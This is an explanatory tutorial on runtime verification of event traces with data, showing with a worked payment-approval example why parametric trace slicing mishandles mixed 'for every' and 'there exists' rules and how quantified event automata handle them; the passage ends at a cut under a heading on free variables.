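# Temporal rules that mix "for every" and "there exists", and why slicing by parameter fails on them

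## What is a temporal rule over events with data, and how does slicing check it?

Runtime verification checks a computer system against a precise rule by examining what the system does when it runs. According to *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, by Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, engineers use it for testing and debugging before deployment, and to guard reliability, safety and security afterward. The paper traces the field's community to a workshop founded in 2001. The program that does the checking is called a monitor. It does less than a proof of correctness, because it examines a single run and gives a verdict only on that run.

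Many of the rules that people want to check are temporal, meaning that they concern the order of events. For example, a program must open a file before closing it, and a company must approve a payment before making it. The earliest monitors checked such rules over bare event names such as "open" and "close", for which finite state machines, regular expressions and simple temporal logic were enough, as Havelund, Reger and colleagues recall in *Monitoring events that carry data*. But real systems have thousands of files and payments, and it matters which file the program closed. Adding this data to events makes both the rule languages and the monitors more complicated.

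### Events, traces and bindings

An event is a name with data values. For example, pay(A, p1) records that payment p1 left account A. A trace is a finite sequence of events in the order they happened. Reger and Rydeheard (2021), in *From parametric trace slicing to rule systems*, define a property as a possibly infinite set of traces. A written rule specifies such a set, and checking a trace means deciding whether it belongs to that set.

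Nobody can list all future payments in advance, so the rule has to use variables. A binding, such as p = p1, assigns concrete values to the rule's variables, but may leave some or all of them without a value. One binding is contained in another if the second gives the same value to every variable that the first assigns. For example, {a = A} is contained in {a = A, p = p1} but not in {a = B, p = p1}. The empty binding, which gives no variable a value, is contained in every binding.

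A rule with variables also has to specify how many of the possible values must satisfy its condition. "For every p" (written ∀p) means that the condition must hold for all payments p. "There exists an m" (∃m) means that it must hold for at least one value of m, and any value that makes it true is called a witness.

Four temporal operators cover everything needed below. Each is true or false at a given position in the trace:

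- *always* φ holds if φ holds at this position and at every later one.
- *eventually* φ holds if φ holds at this position or at some later one.
- *once* φ holds if φ holds at this position or at some earlier one.
- φ *since* ψ holds if ψ held at this position or at some earlier one, and φ has held at every position after that, up to and including this one.

The last of these is the natural way to express a permission that someone can take away. "No revoke(ana, A) since grant(ana, A)" is true from the moment Ana receives authority over account A until she loses it. If she later gets it back, the condition becomes true again, because the newer grant has no revocation after it.

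### Cutting the trace into slices

*Quantified Event Automata*, by Barringer, Falcone and colleagues, uses the rule that for any file f, the events open(f) and close(f) must alternate, starting with open. Its example trace is open(1), close(2), close(1). A monitor that ignored the data would treat the first two events as "open, close" and report no violation, although file 1 is still open and the program has closed file 2, which it never opened.

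Reger and Rydeheard sort the methods for events with data into four families: trace slicing, first-order extensions of temporal logic, rule systems and stream processing. Chen and Roşu (2009) introduced parametric trace slicing in *Parametric Trace Slicing and Monitoring*. It cuts the trace into one slice per binding, removes the values from the events in each slice, and gives each slice to an ordinary monitor that checks the order of the event names.

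The definition goes through the trace event by event. Write τ for a trace, θ for the binding whose slice is wanted, and e⟨θ′⟩ for an event with name e whose values form the binding θ′. Then:

```
slice(empty trace, θ)  =  empty trace
slice(τ e⟨θ′⟩, θ)      =  slice(τ, θ) e    if θ′ is contained in θ
slice(τ e⟨θ′⟩, θ)      =  slice(τ, θ)      otherwise
```

The slice of a trace τ for a binding θ consists of exactly the events whose own bindings are contained in θ. If P is the rule for bare event names, the verdict for θ on τ is P(slice(τ, θ)).

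The file trace has two bindings of interest, f = 1 and f = 2. The slice for f = 1 is "open, close", which alternates properly. The slice for f = 2 is only "close", with no "open" before it, so the program broke the rule on file 2.

Files need only one variable. Containment matters more when events carry values for some of the variables and not for others. In Roşu and Chen (2012), in *Semantics and Algorithms for Parametric Monitoring*, the journal version of the work, one example concerns a Java program that steps through a collection of items, here a vector v, by means of a helper object called an iterator, i. The program must not change the vector while an iterator is still in use on it. The trace is create(v1, i1), next(i1), create(v1, i2), update(v1), next(i1). The event update(v1) mentions no iterator, so its binding {v = v1} is contained in both {v = v1, i = i1} and {v = v1, i = i2},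 and it enters both slices:

- for v1 and i1: create, next, update, next
- for v1 and i2: create, update

The slice for i1 contains a "next" after an "update", which is the forbidden pattern. The slice for i2 does not.

An event that carries more values than the binding stays out of the binding's slice, and Roşu and Chen stress that this is necessary. In another of their examples, a procedure begins, acquires and releases resources r1 and r2, and then ends. The events "begin" and "end" carry no data, so they enter every slice, and the slice for the empty binding contains nothing else. If acquire(r1) and release(r2) could enter it too, it would mix events on different resources, which slicing is supposed to prevent.

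Because the slices contain only bare names, P can be written in any language. Roşu and Chen give examples using state machines, regular expressions, temporal formulas and context-free grammars. They implemented slicing in JavaMOP, a monitoring tool for Java programs that accepts the different languages as plug-ins.

The definition gives one verdict per binding but does not specify how to combine them. Roşu and Chen warn against treating their variables as "for every" variables, because an engineer may write down the bad behaviour instead of the good, as in the iterator rule, where a match is a violation. The warning is mathematically fair but changes little in ordinary use, because the monitor raises an alarm as soon as any binding fails, so a trace passes only if all of its bindings pass. This original form of the method, in which every binding must pass, is universal-only slicing. It cannot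 express "there exists", a restriction that Barringer and colleagues set out to lift with their quantified event automata.

### Why slicing is fast

No real monitor stores the slices. For each binding it needs only the state that the ordinary monitor would be in after reading that slice, and a table from bindings to states is enough. When open(1) arrives, the monitor forms the binding f = 1 from the value in the event, finds the entry for that binding, and moves the state along by one "open". Then it can throw the event away. On the file trace the table develops like this:

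| Event | State for f = 1 | State for f = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| open(1) | open | no entry yet |
| close(2) | open | error |
| close(1) | closed | error |

Barringer and colleagues attribute the efficiency of slicing to this direct lookup from event to state. The monitor does not search the history or compare the new event with old ones. If a rule has one variable and every event carries a value for it, each event involves exactly one entry, however many files the program has used.

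When a rule has several variables, an event such as update(v1) must advance the state of every binding that contains v = v1, so Roşu and Chen keep an index from each binding to the larger ones already in the table. Relevant events may also have happened before a binding first appeared. In the resource example, "begin" comes before acquire(r1), and the slice for r1 has to include it. The algorithm therefore gives each new binding a copy of the state of the largest binding in the table that the new one contains. For r1 that is the empty binding, whose state already reflects the "begin".

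Some of the memory use is unavoidable. Roşu and Chen point out that if a server must authenticate each key before using it, any monitor for this rule has to store every authenticated key to check later uses, unless it has extra information about the program. The table can therefore grow without limit. In the worst case, where many bindings are compatible with each new event, the time per event grows too.

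They measured the overhead of slicing with JavaMOP by monitoring five rules about Java collections on 15 benchmark programs. The hardware was a Pentium 4, so the results are dated. On 12 of the programs, JavaMOP added less than 80% to the running time for every rule. The other three create very large numbers of iterators, and their overhead reached several hundred percent. The heaviest program, bloat, created 941,466 iterators in one run. Checking the rule against changing a collection during iteration added 569% to its running time with JavaMOP and 19,194% with Tracematches, a rival tool that treats the data differently.

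### A rule that slicing gets right

The simplest approval rule is "pay(p) only after approve(p)". For the moment it leaves out who approved the payment and which account the money comes from. As a formula:

```
for every p:  always ( pay(p) → once approve(p) )
```

This is Roşu and Chen's rule about authenticating keys before use, with different names. The monitor for a single payment needs three states: unapproved, approved and violated. An "approve" moves it from unapproved to approved. A "pay" in the unapproved state moves it to violated, where it stays.

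Suppose the trace is approve(p1), pay(p2), pay(p1), approve(p2). The slice for p1 is "approve, pay", which satisfies the rule. The slice for p2 is "pay, approve", so the monitor reports a violation at pay(p2), the second event of the trace, and the later approval does not change that verdict.

One slice per p is enough here because once p has a value, say p1, the formula mentions only events that carry p1. The slice for p1 contains all of those events in their original order. Whether some approve(p1) came before a given pay(p1) depends only on these events and their order, so the answer on the slice is the same as on the full trace. The monitor can therefore check each payment separately and combine the answers with "for every", as universal-only slicing does.

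(The argument would need more care with an operator for "the event just before this one". In a slice, the event just before is the previous event *for that binding*, and any number of unrelated events may lie between the two in the full trace. Roşu and Chen use this to advantage in a rule that a program must check that an iterator has a next element directly before fetching it.)

"Once" means that there was some earlier moment at which the approval happened, so it is a kind of existence claim, but it ranges over moments in the trace, not over data. The only data variable in the rule is p, which is bound by "for every".

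### The approver rule

Few organisations would be content with that rule, because it accepts an approval from anybody. A more realistic one has three variables: a manager m, an account a and a payment p. There are four kinds of event. The events grant(m, a) and revoke(m, a) give a manager authority over an account and take it away, approve(m, p) records that a manager approved a payment, and pay(a, p) records that the payment left the account. The approver rule is then:

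*Every payment p from account a needs someone who approved p earlier and who holds authority over a when it is paid.*

As a formula:

```
always, for every a and p:
    pay(a, p)  →  there exists m such that
                      once approve(m, p)
                      and ( no revoke(m, a) since grant(m, a) )
```

The rule tests authority at the time of payment, so a manager who approves p on Monday and loses the account on Tuesday cannot justify a payment on Wednesday. A manager who approves p before receiving authority can justify the payment, provided the grant comes before the payment. A company that doesn't want this could use a stricter rule that also tests authority at the time of approval. The "there exists" is inside the "always", after a and p have their values, so different payments may have different approvers. For each payment, the same person m must meet both conditions.

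The following trace, T1, puts the rule to work. It has two managers, Ana and Ben, two accounts, A and B, and two payments:

| Step | Event | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | grant(ana, A) | Ana receives authority over account A |
| 2 | grant(ben, B) | Ben receives authority over account B |
| 3 | approve(ana, p1) | Ana approves payment p1 |
| 4 | pay(A, p1) | p1 leaves account A |
| 5 | approve(ben, p2) | Ben approves payment p2 |
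| 6 | pay(A, p2) | p2 leaves account A |

At step 4 the payment is p1 and the account is A. Ana approved p1 at step 3. She received authority over A at step 1, and nobody has revoked it. Ana is a witness, so the payment is legitimate.

At step 6 the payment is p2 and the account is again A. Only Ben has approved p2, but his authority covers account B. Ana still has authority over A, but she never approved p2. No single value of m satisfies both conditions, so the payment breaks the rule.

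## When does "every payment has an earlier approval" defeat slicing?

The phrase "every payment has an earlier approval" contains an implicit "there exists", because somebody must have given the approval. Whether slicing still works depends on what else the rule requires of that person.

### Three rules about approval

The simplest rule, "pay(p) only after approve(p)", gives slicing no trouble, because the two events share the key p and carry no other data.

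Now suppose that the system also logs who gave the approval, so that the event becomes approve(m, p). The rule still asks only for an approval from somebody:

```
for every p:  always ( pay(p) → there exists m such that once approve(m, p) )
```

On paper this is a quantifier alternation, a "there exists" inside the scope of a "for every". But "someone approved p at some earlier moment" means the same as "at some earlier moment, someone approved p", so the quantifier can move inward until it stands directly in front of the event:

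```
there exists m such that once approve(m, p)
    =  once ( there exists m such that approve(m, p) )
```

The part in brackets is just the event "somebody approved p". An engineer can record it as approve(p), without the approver's name, which reduces the rule to the simplest one.

The approver's name must be removed from the approval event before slicing starts. The event approve(ana, p1) has the binding {m = ana, p = p1}, which is not contained in {p = p1}. If the name stays in, the slice for p1 omits the approval, and the monitor rejects every payment. Roşu and Chen warn against confusing the choice of which data the events carry with the slicing of the resulting trace. In their example, a program creates a collection c1 from a map m1 and later updates the map. If the creation event carries both values, the slice for m1 contains only the update. If the engineer cares only about maps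 and records the creation with m1 alone, the slice contains both events.

The approver rule does not allow this simplification because its m occurs in two conditions, "once approve(m, p)" and "no revoke(m, a) since grant(m, a)", and the same person has to meet both. A "there exists" cannot be split across an "and", because one person may have approved p2 while a different person has authority over account A. Removing m from the events removes the only link between the approval and the authority.

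Even the authority condition can't be checked without the person's name. After grant(ana, A), grant(ben, A), revoke(ben, A), Ana still controls the account. If the company instead grants Ben authority over A twice and then revokes it, nobody controls the account. Without names, both histories are "grant, grant, revoke".

If the existential variable doesn't have to match across two events, the engineer can drop it and slice as usual.

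### Both failures on T1

In trace T1, Ana justifies the payment of p1, but nobody justifies the payment of p2.

Suppose that the engineer removes m from the events and slices over a and p:

| Binding | Slice |
|---|---|
| A, p1 | grant, approve, pay |
| A, p2 | grant, approve, pay |
| B, p1 | grant, approve |
| B, p2 | grant, approve |

In the slice for A and p2, the grant is Ana's and the approval is Ben's, but the monitor reads only the names of the events, so it accepts the bad payment. No other monitor could use these slices to tell the bad payment from the good one, because both have the same slice.

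The obvious remedy is to keep m in the events and slice over all three variables. Four of the complete bindings contain a payment:

| Account | Payment | Manager | Slice | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | p1 | ana | grant, approve, pay | pass |
| A | p1 | ben | pay | fail |
| A | p2 | ana | grant, pay | fail |
| A | p2 | ben | approve, pay | fail |

Universal-only slicing requires every row to pass, so in effect every manager in the company must approve every payment. It therefore raises an alarm at step 4, on the legitimate payment, because Ben did not approve p1 and has no authority over A. Its verdict of "violated" is correct for the whole of T1, but only because step 6 breaks the rule. The alarm comes two steps early and concerns the wrong payment. If T1 ended after step 4, the verdict would be wrong.

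(A real monitor's table would have no entry for A, p1 and Ben, since no event connects Ben with either. This doesn't save the verdict. Roşu and Chen prove that a binding missing from the table has the same slice as the largest binding in the table that it contains. Here that is {a = A, p = p1}, and its slice is also "pay".)

The second table contains the information the rule needs. One row for p1 passes, and no row for p2 does. Universal-only slicing combines these rows incorrectly. A quantified event automaton fixes this by requiring, for each account and payment, at least one manager whose row passes.

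### Three limits of the original method

In the paper that introduced these automata, Barringer and colleagues name three restrictions of parametric trace slicing and give a rule that violates each.

*Each event name has one list of variables.* Their example concerns philosophers who must not talk at the same time, so if one starts, another may not start until the first has stopped. The rule has to mention start(x) and start(y) for two different philosophers. When start(1) arrives, the monitor must turn it into a single binding, but 1 could be a value for x or for y. Roşu and Chen's definition does not impose this restriction, because in their theory every event arrives with its values already attached to variables. A running program supplies only the name and the value. A rule that two different managers must approve each payment has the same problem, because it needs both approve(m, p)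 and approve(n, p).

*Every variable takes part in slicing, so its value stays fixed within a slice.* Bids at an auction should rise, so bid(hat, 5) is an error after bid(hat, 1) and bid(hat, 10). Slicing by item and amount puts the three bids in separate slices, and the monitor never compares them. Slicing by item alone and removing the amounts produces the slice "bid, bid, bid", which has no numbers to compare. The item has to stay fixed while the amount changes. Monitors for slices can count events, which is how one of Roşu and Chen's examples calculates how often an action succeeds, but the amount of a bid is not a count of events.

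Universal-only slicing treats every variable as "for every". Suppose an election requires every voter to belong to some party and rank all of that party's candidates. The quantifiers run "for every voter, there exists a party, for every candidate". Universal-only slicing would require each voter to belong to every party.

The approver rule seems at first to break only the restriction to universal variables. Each of its four event names has a single list of variables, and the witness for any one payment event is a single person.

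Tool builders still use the original definition. *A Generic and Efficient Python Runtime Verification System and its Large-scale Evaluation* (2025) presents PyMOP, a monitoring tool for Python programs that slices traces as Roşu and Chen defined. For example, it separates the events of different files, then checks the order in which a program tests its access to each file and opens that file. The restriction to "for every" does not affect rules of this kind.

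### What negation can recover

An engineer can get some existential rules out of a universal-only tool by checking the opposite rule. "There exists a p with property φ" is true exactly when "every p lacks property φ" is false:

```
there exists p such that φ(p)   =   not ( for every p: not φ(p) )
```

To check the rule "at least one payment had an earlier approval", the engineer gives the tool its negation, "no payment had an earlier approval". In the trace approve(p1), pay(p2), pay(p1), approve(p2), the slice for p1 is "approve, pay", so the tool raises an alarm at the third event. The alarm shows that p1 is a witness for the original existential rule. If a trace ends without an alarm, the existential rule is false for that trace.

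Negation turns every "for every" into a "there exists" and every "there exists" into a "for every". A rule with only one kind of quantifier becomes a rule with only the other kind. A mixed rule stays mixed:

```
not ( for every p: there exists m such that φ(p, m) )
    =   there exists p such that for every m: not φ(p, m)
```

So the trick does not work for the approver rule. One might still hope that some ingenious data-free monitor P, run on the slices over a, p and m, would give the right answer. T1 is enough to rule this out. (The argument is not from the papers cited, but it uses only the definition of a slice.)

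Suppose a trace passes when *every* binding passes. The first four events of T1 satisfy the approver rule, so P must accept all of their slices. These slices include "grant", for Ben and account B, and "pay", for Ben, account A and payment p1. Deleting Ana's two events leaves the trace grant(ben, B), pay(A, p1), in which nobody has approved the payment. Its only slices are "grant", "pay" and the empty slice. P accepts all three, so the monitor accepts a trace that breaks the rule.

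Suppose instead that a trace passes when *at least one* binding passes, the condition that negation gives. The first four events of T1 satisfy the rule, so P must accept the slice of some binding. This binding need not include p2, because p2 has not yet appeared and any unused identifier would give the same slice. Steps 5 and 6 both carry p2, so they add nothing to the slice, and the binding still passes at the end of T1. The monitor therefore accepts the whole trace although step 6 breaks the rule, as it would for any bad payment that follows one in order.

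### When a slice can stand in for the trace

Reger and Rydeheard approached the matter from the side of logic in 2015. They asked which formulas of first-order temporal logic, that is, temporal logic with quantifiers over data, a monitor can check by slicing. Their central notion is sliceability. A formula is sliceable if it has the same truth value on the trace as on the slice. For a formula φ whose variables take their values from a binding θ, this means:

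```
φ is true on τ under θ    exactly when    φ is true on slice(τ, θ) under θ
```

The formula "always (pay(p) → once approve(p))" meets this condition, because the slice for a payment keeps every event that the formula mentions.

The temporal part of a formula can make it fail the condition even without quantifiers. "Always approve(p)" is false under p = p1 on the trace approve(p1), pay(p2), because the second event is not an approval of p1. The slice for p1 contains only "approve", so the formula is true on the slice.

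One of Reger and Rydeheard's formulas shows what goes wrong with quantifiers:

```
there exists x such that
    always ( f(x) → there exists y such that eventually h(x, y) )
```

The formula requires a value x for which each f(x) has an h(x, y) at the same moment or later, for some y. On the trace f(1), h(1, 2), the formula is true with x = 1, because h(1, 2) follows f(1). But the slice for {x = 1} contains only f(1), because h(1, 2) also carries a value for y, so the formula is false on the slice.

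To bring h back into the slice, the binding must give y a value as well, and so the quantifier on y has to move to the front:

```
there exist x and y such that
    always ( f(x) → eventually h(x, y) )
```

This formula is stronger than the original. In the original, y can differ between occurrences of f(x), whereas here the same y must work for every occurrence. The infinite trace f(1), h(1, 1), f(1), h(1, 2), f(1), h(1, 3) and so on satisfies the original formula but not this one, because each h(1, y) occurs only once and infinitely many f(1) come after it.

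This example needs an infinite trace. On a finite trace, an h that comes after the last f(1) also comes after all the earlier ones, so its y works for every f(1) and the two formulas agree. This is because a late h satisfies "eventually h" for every f before it, and no later event can undo that. The approver rule lacks this property because a manager can lose authority, so a finite trace is enough to make its two forms disagree.

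In outline, Reger and Rydeheard's sliceable fragment allows "for every" and "there exists" to mix in a prefix before the whole temporal formula, but not inside it. They show how to translate formulas of such a fragment into automata whose meaning is based on slicing. The fragment is therefore larger than one that allows only "for every", and it includes "for every a and p there exists m", provided all three quantifiers come first.

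Some quantifiers can move to the front without changing the rule. "Always, for every p" means the same as "for every p, always", since both cover every combination of a moment and a payment. In the approver rule, the quantifiers on a and p can therefore move in front of the "always". The "there exists m" cannot, in general, move there too, because "at each moment there is someone who serves" is a weaker claim than "there is someone who serves at every moment".

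The main conceptual limitation of their approach, according to Roşu and Chen, is that it allows variables only at the top level. They accepted this to keep the approach general, because engineers may write the rule for a single slice in any language, which leaves no common syntax for adding another quantifier. Roşu and Chen add that nested variables are harder to understand and slow down the systems that support them.

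A monitor can also split a trace and keep the values in its events. Schneider, Basin and colleagues do this for first-order temporal monitors in *Scalable Online First-Order Monitoring*, but their method copies some events into several parts.

### The same approver throughout, or a new one each time

A quantifier in front of the whole temporal formula is a prefix quantifier, and one inside a temporal operator is an embedded quantifier. The approver rule has an embedded "there exists m". Moving it to the front gives the prefix form:

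```
for every a and p:  there exists m such that
    always ( pay(a, p)  →  once approve(m, p)
                           and ( no revoke(m, a) since grant(m, a) ) )
```

On T1 the two forms agree. Ana serves as the witness for p1 in both, and p2 has no witness in either. They come apart on a second trace, T2, in which account A pays p3 twice, perhaps because it is an invoice with two instalments:

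| Step | Event | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | grant(ana, A) | Ana receives authority over account A |
| 2 | approve(ana, p3) | Ana approves payment p3 |
| 3 | pay(A, p3) | p3 leaves account A |
| 4 | revoke(ana, A) | Ana loses authority over account A |
| 5 | grant(ben, A) | Ben receives authority over account A |
| 6 | approve(ben, p3) | Ben approves payment p3 |
| 7 | pay(A, p3) | p3 leaves account A again |

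At step 3, Ana has approved p3 and has authority over A, and at step 7 the same is true of Ben. Both payment events have a witness, so the approver rule holds.

The prefix form is false on the same trace. Ana cannot be the single witness, because she lost her authority before step 7. Ben cannot be the witness either, because at step 3 he had neither approved p3 nor received authority. The slices lead to the same result:

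- for A, p3 and Ana: grant, approve, pay, revoke, pay
- for A, p3 and Ben: pay, grant, approve, pay

Ana's slice fails at its last event, and Ben's fails at its first. A monitor that accepts p3 if at least one manager's slice passes therefore reports a violation, even though the company followed the rule.

If one manager is a witness for all the payment events of p3, then each event has a witness, so the embedded form is true whenever the prefix form is. A monitor for the prefix form may therefore raise false alarms about the approver rule, but it will never miss a bad payment. If the monitor can block payments, a false alarm will block a legitimate payment.

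The order of the quantifiers within the prefix is a separate matter. "For every payment, some approver" allows different payments to have different approvers. "Some approver for every payment" requires one person who can justify them all:

```
there exists m such that for every a and p:
    always ( pay(a, p)  →  once approve(m, p)
                           and ( no revoke(m, a) since grant(m, a) ) )
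```

Suppose that in the last step of T1 the payment p2 leaves account B instead of A. Ben approved it and has authority over B, so now both payments are legitimate, one through Ana and the other through Ben. Nobody can justify both, and the formula with m in first place is false. The table compares the three readings:

| Trace | A witness for each payment event | One witness for each account and payment | One witness for everything |
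|---|---|---|---|
| T1, steps 1 to 4 | true | true | true |
| T1 with pay(B, p2) at step 6 | true | true | false |
| T2 | true | false | false |
| T1 | false | false | false |

Ordinary English does not separate these readings well. "Every payment needs an approver" could mean either of the first two, so whoever writes the rule as a formula has to choose between them.

### When the difference disappears

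T2 depends on paying the same identifier twice. If each payment identifier occurs in at most one "pay" event in a trace, and there is at least one possible value for m, then the embedded and prefix forms of the approver rule have the same truth value on that trace. The proof is short and is not from the papers cited.

Write W(a, p, m) for the condition that m has to meet, "once approve(m, p) and (no revoke(m, a) since grant(m, a))".

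The prefix form implies the embedded form, and this direction needs neither assumption. If the prefix form is true, then for each a and p there is a single m that satisfies W(a, p, m) whenever pay(a, p) occurs. This m is a witness at each of those moments, so the embedded form is true.

*From embedded to prefix.* Suppose that the embedded form is true, and choose any a and p. There are two possibilities:

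- If pay(a, p) never occurs, then "pay(a, p) → W(a, p, m)" is true at every moment for any m whatever. Any value of m will do, and by assumption there is one.
- If pay(a, p) occurs, it occurs at exactly one moment. The embedded form supplies a witness m for that moment. At all other moments there is no pay(a, p), so the implication is true for this m as well, and the same m serves for the whole trace.

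Either way a single m serves for a and p. Since the choice of a and p was free, the prefix form is true.

The proof uses nothing about approvals or grants, so W could be any other condition on a, p and m. It also works under the slightly weaker assumption that no pair of account and payment occurs twice. Universal-only slicing can check this assumption on its own by testing that no "pay" follows another "pay" within any slice over a and p. A company that isn't sure whether its identifiers are unique can run this check alongside the approver rule and distrust violations of the prefix form for any pair that fails it.

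If a system reuses identifiers, the engineer can add a serial number n to each payment event, so that T2 contains pay(A, p3, 1) and pay(A, p3, 2). With the prefix "for every a, p and n there exists m", Ana is the witness for n = 1 and Ben for n = 2, so the rule correctly passes. This makes the table larger, because every payment event adds new bindings, whereas a repeated payment of p3 would otherwise have used existing entries.

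## How do quantified event automata handle mixed quantifiers?

Slicing by account, payment and manager gives the right rows for the prefix form of the approver rule, but universal-only slicing combines them incorrectly. In 2012 Barringer and colleagues introduced quantified event automata (QEAs), which let the engineer specify how to combine the rows. A QEA consists of a list of quantifiers, such as "for every a, for every p, there exists m", followed by an automaton that reads one slice.

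### The automaton and the quantifier list

The automaton inside a QEA, called an event automaton, has a finite set of states, including one initial state and some final states. Its alphabet is a finite set of events such as approve(m, p), whose arguments may be variables or fixed values. Each transition is labeled with an event from the alphabet and may also have a guard and an assignment. A guard is a condition on the variables' current values that must be true for the automaton to take the transition. An assignment changes those values when the automaton takes the transition. If no transition fits an event, the automaton stays in its current state, so the engineer has to draw only the transitions that matter.

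If two transitions fit the same event, the automaton follows both. It accepts a slice if at least one run ends in a final state.

The quantifier list contains some or all of the variables, each at most once. A variable not in the list is a free variable.

Each quantified variable ranges over its derived domain. This is the set of values that the variable receives when events in the trace match events in the alphabet. On T1, the variable m has the derived domain {ana, ben}, because these are the only managers in the trace. The acceptance rule works through the quantifiers from the outside in. Here θ is the binding built so far, and Dom(x) is the derived domain of x:

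```
"for every x" + rest      true if the rest is true under θ with x = d added,
                          for every d in Dom(x)
"there exists x" + rest   true if the rest is true under θ with x = d added,
                          for at least one d in Dom(x)
no quantifiers left       true if the automaton for θ accepts the slice for θ
```

The automaton for θ is the event automaton with its quantified variables replaced by their values in θ. Its slice contains every event in the trace that matches the resulting alphabet. These events keep their data, which the guards and assignments may use.

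The slice depends on the alphabet, so the same event name can appear with different lists of variables. The rule that two different managers must approve each payment can use both approve(m, p) and approve(n, p), with "there exists m, there exists n" at the end of the quantifier list. Quantifiers can also have guards, and the guard n ≠ m on "there exists n" prevents Ana from counting as both managers.

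### Candidate Selection

The election rule from the previous section, which Barringer and colleagues call Candidate Selection, has the quantifiers "for every voter v, there exists a party p, for every candidate c". Its event automaton has four states in a row:

```
1 --member(v, p)--> 2 --candidate(c, p)--> 3 --rank(v, c, r)--> 4
```

States 2 and 4 are final. State 2 is final because a voter does not have to rank someone who is not a candidate for the party. The variable r, the position that the voter gives the candidate, is free.

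In the example trace, Tom joins the red party and Ali joins the blue party. Jim and Flo then become candidates for the red party, and Don for the blue. Finally, Tom ranks Jim first and Ali ranks Don first.

Two voters, two parties and three candidates make 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 complete bindings. The table gives the state in which the automaton ends for each:

| Voter and party | c = jim | c = flo | c = don |
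|---|---|---|---|
| tom, red | 4, pass | 3, fail | 2, pass |
| tom, blue | 1, fail | 1, fail | 1, fail |
| ali, red | 1, fail | 1, fail | 1, fail |
| ali, blue | 2, pass | 2, pass | 4, pass |

Five bindings pass, but the verdict depends on where they are in the table. "For every c" requires every entry in a row to pass, and "there exists p" requires at least one such row for each voter. Ali's row for the blue party passes. Tom's row for the red party fails because he has not ranked Flo, and he never joined the blue party, so the QEA rejects the trace. Adding rank(tom, flo, 2) to the trace moves the failing entry in Tom's red row from state 3 to state 4, and the QEA then accepts.

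The automaton works correctly only if memberships come before candidacies in the log. If candidate(flo, red) came before member(tom, red), the automaton would ignore the candidacy in state 1 and then move to state 2, and Tom would pass without ranking Flo. An engineer who cannot count on this order has to add states for the other one.

### The approver rule as a QEA

Grants and approvals can also come in either order, so the automaton for the approver rule needs a state for each combination. The papers cited here do not discuss the approver rule, but what follows applies their definitions to it. The quantifier list is "for every a, for every p, there exists m", and the table gives the transitions. A dash means the automaton stays in its current state.

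| State | grant(m, a) | revoke(m, a) | approve(m, p) | pay(a, p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: neither authority nor approval | 2 | – | 3 | 5 |
| 2: authority only | – | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 3: approval only | 4 | – | – | 5 |
| 4: both | – | 3 | – | – |
| 5: violated | – | – | – | – |

All states except 5 are final. No guards or assignments are necessary.

On T1 each of the three variables has two values, which makes eight bindings:

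| Account and payment | m = ana | m = ben | Is there a witness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, p1 | grant, approve, pay: pass | pay: fail | yes, Ana |
| A, p2 | grant, pay: fail | approve, pay: fail | no |
| B, p1 | approve: pass | grant: pass | yes, either |
| B, p2 | empty slice: pass | grant, approve: pass | yes, either |

Neither Ana nor Ben satisfies the condition for A and p2, so the QEA rejects T1. It still accepts after step 4, because Ana's row passes for A and p1, which is enough even though Ben's fails. The QEA therefore raises the alarm at step 6 for the right payment, whereas universal-only slicing raised it at step 4 for a legitimate one.

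The engineer can reorder the quantifiers without changing the automaton. If "there exists m" came first, a single column of the table would have to pass in every row. But all the quantifiers still come before the automaton, so the QEA expresses the prefix form and rejects T2.

### Checking in one pass

Applying the acceptance rule takes two passes over the trace, one to collect the derived domains and one to run the automata. A monitor of a live system must do both in a single pass. To do this, Barringer and colleagues adapt the table of bindings and states from the original slicing method. Their table includes partial bindings, which give values to only some of the quantified variables.

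The first event in T1, grant(ana, A), creates an entry for {a = A, m = ana} in state 2, which records Ana's authority. No payment has appeared yet, but the grant belongs in the slice of every payment that might later leave account A. When p2 first appears at step 5, the monitor creates an entry for {a = A, p = p2, m = ana}. As in the original method, it copies the state of the largest existing part of the new binding, which is {a = A, m = ana} in state 2.

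When two entries agree on their shared variables, the monitor also adds their combination, so there is always a single largest part to copy from.

The quantifiers apply only to complete bindings, so the state of a partial binding is not a verdict. At step 4, the event pay(A, p1) moves the entry for the partial binding {a = A, p = p1} to state 5, even though Ana justifies the payment. This entry is for managers who have not appeared yet. If a manager called Cara joins later, her entry for A and p1 starts in state 5, which is correct because she had approved nothing when the payment left the account.

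After each event, the monitor evaluates the quantifiers over the table and returns one of four verdicts, which distinguish provisional answers from final ones. If a complete binding is missing from the table, the monitor treats its slice as empty. For the Candidate Selection trace, Barringer and colleagues print a table of 6 partial and 9 complete bindings. The other three complete bindings have empty slices, so they would still be in state 1.

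Every additional variable multiplies the number of possible bindings. For a company with 50 managers, 200 accounts and 10,000 payments, the approver rule has 50 × 200 × 10,000 = 100 million complete bindings. If each payment leaves only one account, 500,000 of these bindings match a payment with the account it leaves, and most of the rest can never affect the verdict. A good implementation avoids creating many of the useless bindings, but the upper limit is still the product of the domain sizes.

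### An empty domain makes "there exists" false

The variables range over values in the trace, so "for every voter" means every voter who appears there. In Candidate Selection, a voter appears by joining a party or ranking a candidate. A voter who does neither does not violate the rule, even though it requires every voter to belong to a party. Detecting such voters requires an event in the log that lists all voters.

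An existential variable has the opposite problem. Suppose the company also wants every payment to follow a request, and the engineer adds request(a, p) to the alphabet of the approver automaton. The first event of the day is request(A, p1). Nobody has yet received authority or approved anything, so the derived domains are:

```
Dom(a) = {A}      Dom(p) = {p1}      Dom(m) = { }
```

For A and p1, the QEA now requires some m in Dom(m), which is empty, so it rejects the trace even though the company has paid nothing. When any manager receives authority over any account, even an unrelated one, Dom(m) is no longer empty and the QEA accepts the trace.

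The earlier comparison of the embedded and prefix forms excluded this case by assuming at least one possible value for m. The original alphabet of the approver rule is safe because its only event without a manager is pay(a, p). If Dom(m) is empty but the other two domains are not, the trace contains a payment that nobody approved, so "reject" is the right answer.

The simplest remedy is to leave request(a, p) out of the approver automaton and check requests with a separate rule, "for every a and p, no payment before a request", which has no existential variable. If one automaton has to check both requests and approvals, the engineer can add an event staff(m) to its alphabet and start every trace with staff(nobody). This fictitious manager never approves anything, so it can serve as a witness only for payments that have not happened.

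### Free variables

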